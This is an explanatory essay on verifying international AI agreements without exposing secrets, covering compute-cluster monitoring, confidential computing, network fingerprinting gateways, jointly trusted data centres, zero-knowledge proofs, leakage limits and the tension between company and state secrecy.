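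Long-range missiles in silos are easy to tell from civilian rockets and have only a few uses, so states have been able to limit them. Biotechnology is much harder to limit. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

Daley puts large training clusters somewhere between the two. They are big, like missile silos, and they need a lot of power and scarce equipment. But a single cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and the armed forces, and it looks the same from outside whatever it is used for.

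Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI than Daley. They expect military AI to be both hard to distinguish from civilian AI and highly integrated, and they found almost no successful agreements on technologies with both traits. The views differ partly because Vaynman and Volpe are considering the software inside weapons and products, while Daley is discussing the computing clusters that train it. A rule on the size of training runs therefore looks more promising than a rule on what a model is for.

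Limits on a technology can also become easier to verify without exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were larger, so telling them apart no longer required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellites, and both changes probably helped. Governments could deliberately make a similar change for AI by keeping data centres away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

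### Filtering what the monitor sees

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* explains why a promise to ignore other secrets isn't enough. The host can confiscate an inspector's notes but can't find out what the inspector remembers. A camera with a fixed view and resolution is safer if the host can examine it. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. It favours old, well-understood equipment, because a state won't want to explain how its best sensors work.

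The equivalent for AI is a computation that reveals only its result. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes a process in which one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other receives the result with proof that the first side used the right program and data. Researchers are working on three main ways to do this.

Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data even from the computer's owner and can certify which program ran. A monitor could receive the certificate instead of the data. Harack and colleagues think this method could be extended quickly to much of the world's AI computing, but it still needs testing against very sophisticated attacks.

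Adding new reporting features to chips would be much slower. Designers such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate, and the new chips would take several years to make up a large share of the total. A rival state would also struggle to trust them, since nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that taps a cluster's network traffic and records fingerprints of it for later checking. The design is still schematic. Harack and colleagues estimate that a focused effort could produce such devices in as little as several months, because they can be built with older chip technology that both sides can inspect or make together. The cost and difficulty of installing them everywhere are unknown.

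**A jointly trusted data centre.** Harack and colleagues would have rival states build and guard a data centre together, so that neither could read what was inside. A check would go like this:

1. While a developer's chips work, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. The developer sends the underlying data, encrypted, to the joint data centre.
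3. The centre confirms that the data matches the commitments, so the developer can't substitute something harmless.
4. The centre runs the monitor's tests on the data and releases only the results.

States would first have to agree on where to put the centre and how to protect it. The tests are also a problem, because a monitor may want to keep them secret but could then use them to find out about something else. Harack and colleagues suggest testing the tests, and concede that this can never be perfect.

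MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines network taps with a similar auditing environment. The system is meant to be something states could quickly add to existing data centres, and it would check declared work partly by running it again. The design is still a working paper open to criticism from other researchers, so it is some way from a finished product.

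A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Arms control researchers have explored using this idea to confirm that two nuclear warheads are the same without revealing their design. An AI developer might similarly prove that a run stayed below a limit without showing its code or data. In MIRI's system, such proofs would replace the repeated computation "if and when they become viable".

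Other obstacles are theoretical. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites known limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that draws on outside resources, even when nothing has to be kept secret. These limits probably matter less for checking a training run, which is mostly arithmetic, than for judging whether a model's advice is sound.

A proof also needs a precise claim to prove. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) notes that current methods can show that a program ran but can't judge what its contents mean, such as whether code amounts to forbidden research. It proposes putting an AI auditor inside a protected part of a computer, where the auditor reads the private files and releases a signed verdict. The design limits the number of questions, which is meant to keep leakage to about 80 bits a session.

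A limit of 80 bits per session protects large secrets much better than small ones. Eighty bits is about ten typed characters, so stealing a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 200 billion sessions. But a count of up to 16 million chips fits into 24 bits, so a single session could reveal three such numbers.

Practical test results are scarce. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that showed a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. This is encouraging because negotiators need to be able to measure leakage before they can bargain over it. But the work doesn't show that the method would hold up across a whole agreement, where a hostile state could combine thousands of answers with its own intelligence.

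States could instead rely on a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side complied, but they rarely do this in bilateral agreements. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that, in a dataset of 99 verification arrangements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones. A neutral inspector has to be impartial and hard to infiltrate, and the UN's inspectors in Iraq show how difficult it is to prevent infiltration. A joint US–Chinese data centre would therefore be unusual, as well as difficult to engineer.

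### Does better analysis make access harder to grant?

Better analysis should help a monitor to detect more from less data. Daley argues that it could also make an agreement harder to reach, through a loop:

1. A state fears that a rival's AI will extract secrets from compliance data, so it hands over less.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Politicians and agencies whose approval the agreement needs point to this doubt and demand stricter verification.
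4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the original fear.

Vaynman judged that using AI for monitoring would make agreements less likely, mainly because neither side could easily show the other what its algorithms could infer.

Daley's argument holds only if better analysis improves spying faster than it improves verification. In the invented example, a deal depends on how much A gains from access for each unit of detection. Suppose full access is worth 0.7 to A, so a deal is possible. If better analysis doubles both what A detects and what else it learns from the same data, B can hand over half as much data, and A will detect and learn as much as before. If detection doubles but what else A learns triples, half the data still gives the same detection but is now worth 1.05 to A, and the deal fails.

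Data shared to prove compliance may give away secrets long after it stops being useful for enforcement. A rival can store the data and analyse it again in ten years with better tools, but detecting a violation that late is of little use. The rival can also combine the data with satellite images, hiring records and publications to learn about matters the agreement doesn't cover.

But a rival can do much of this without an agreement. If satellites and public records already reveal a data centre's size and power supply, an inspection gives away less. Better outside monitoring might make a closed deal possible, which would avoid the trade-off. Some secrets lose value quickly, so a state could delay its reports until they had, but this would also delay the discovery of cheating.

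The political part of Daley's loop has a precedent. A nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, and opponents of a comprehensive test ban argued that even a small chance of hiding a test this way made a ban unacceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about training spread over many sites. But in the missile talks of the 1980s, the US reduced its demands for access once it considered what Soviet inspectors would see. Negotiators can reduce the danger of the loop, and Daley offers ways to slow it.

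His main proposal is "filterability". The agreement would specify what each monitoring method can reveal, experts would test the method for leaks under repeated questions, and the inspected state would get a record of what happened to its information. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a commercial version of such a record. Before the system releases any data derived from a user, it must record the release in a log that the user can read. A state could use a similar log to see what had left a monitoring system, but not what a rival later inferred from it.

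Daley also wants the two sides to test equipment together before their positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, and AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

### Company secrets and state secrets

At most data centres, the secrets at risk would belong to a company as well as a state. A new training method is worth money to a competitor and may give a rival government military power. Companies and states can both use a genuine secret as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. The same technical filters could protect the secrets of both.

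But a company's own government is a much safer monitor than a rival state, because a regulator normally gains little by exploiting what it learns. The law can compel a company to open its records and punish officials who leak them. A state has no court that could reliably force a rival to return its secrets or stop using them. A company can sometimes get compensation for a lost trade secret, but money would do little for a state that had exposed a military weakness.

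A regulator can therefore ask for far more detail than a foreign inspector could. For example, it could read a developer's full test results and tell other governments only whether the developer had complied. But a finding of compliance would reassure those governments only if they trusted the regulator.

Company secrecy can also obstruct an agreement between states. Talks on inspections for biological weapons failed partly because of concerns about commercial confidentiality and disputes about biodefence and export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may delay verification of AI before technical limits do. Developers, cloud providers and chip makers would have to do much of the monitoring, and each has different interests to protect.

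A company and its government won't always agree on what to keep secret. A government might accept the exposure of some training methods in return for a treaty, while the developer would bear most of the commercial loss. Or a developer might be willing to open a cluster to inspection, but its government might object because an intelligence agency rents part of it. Negotiators would have to settle both kinds of objection before a foreign monitor could connect anything to the network.
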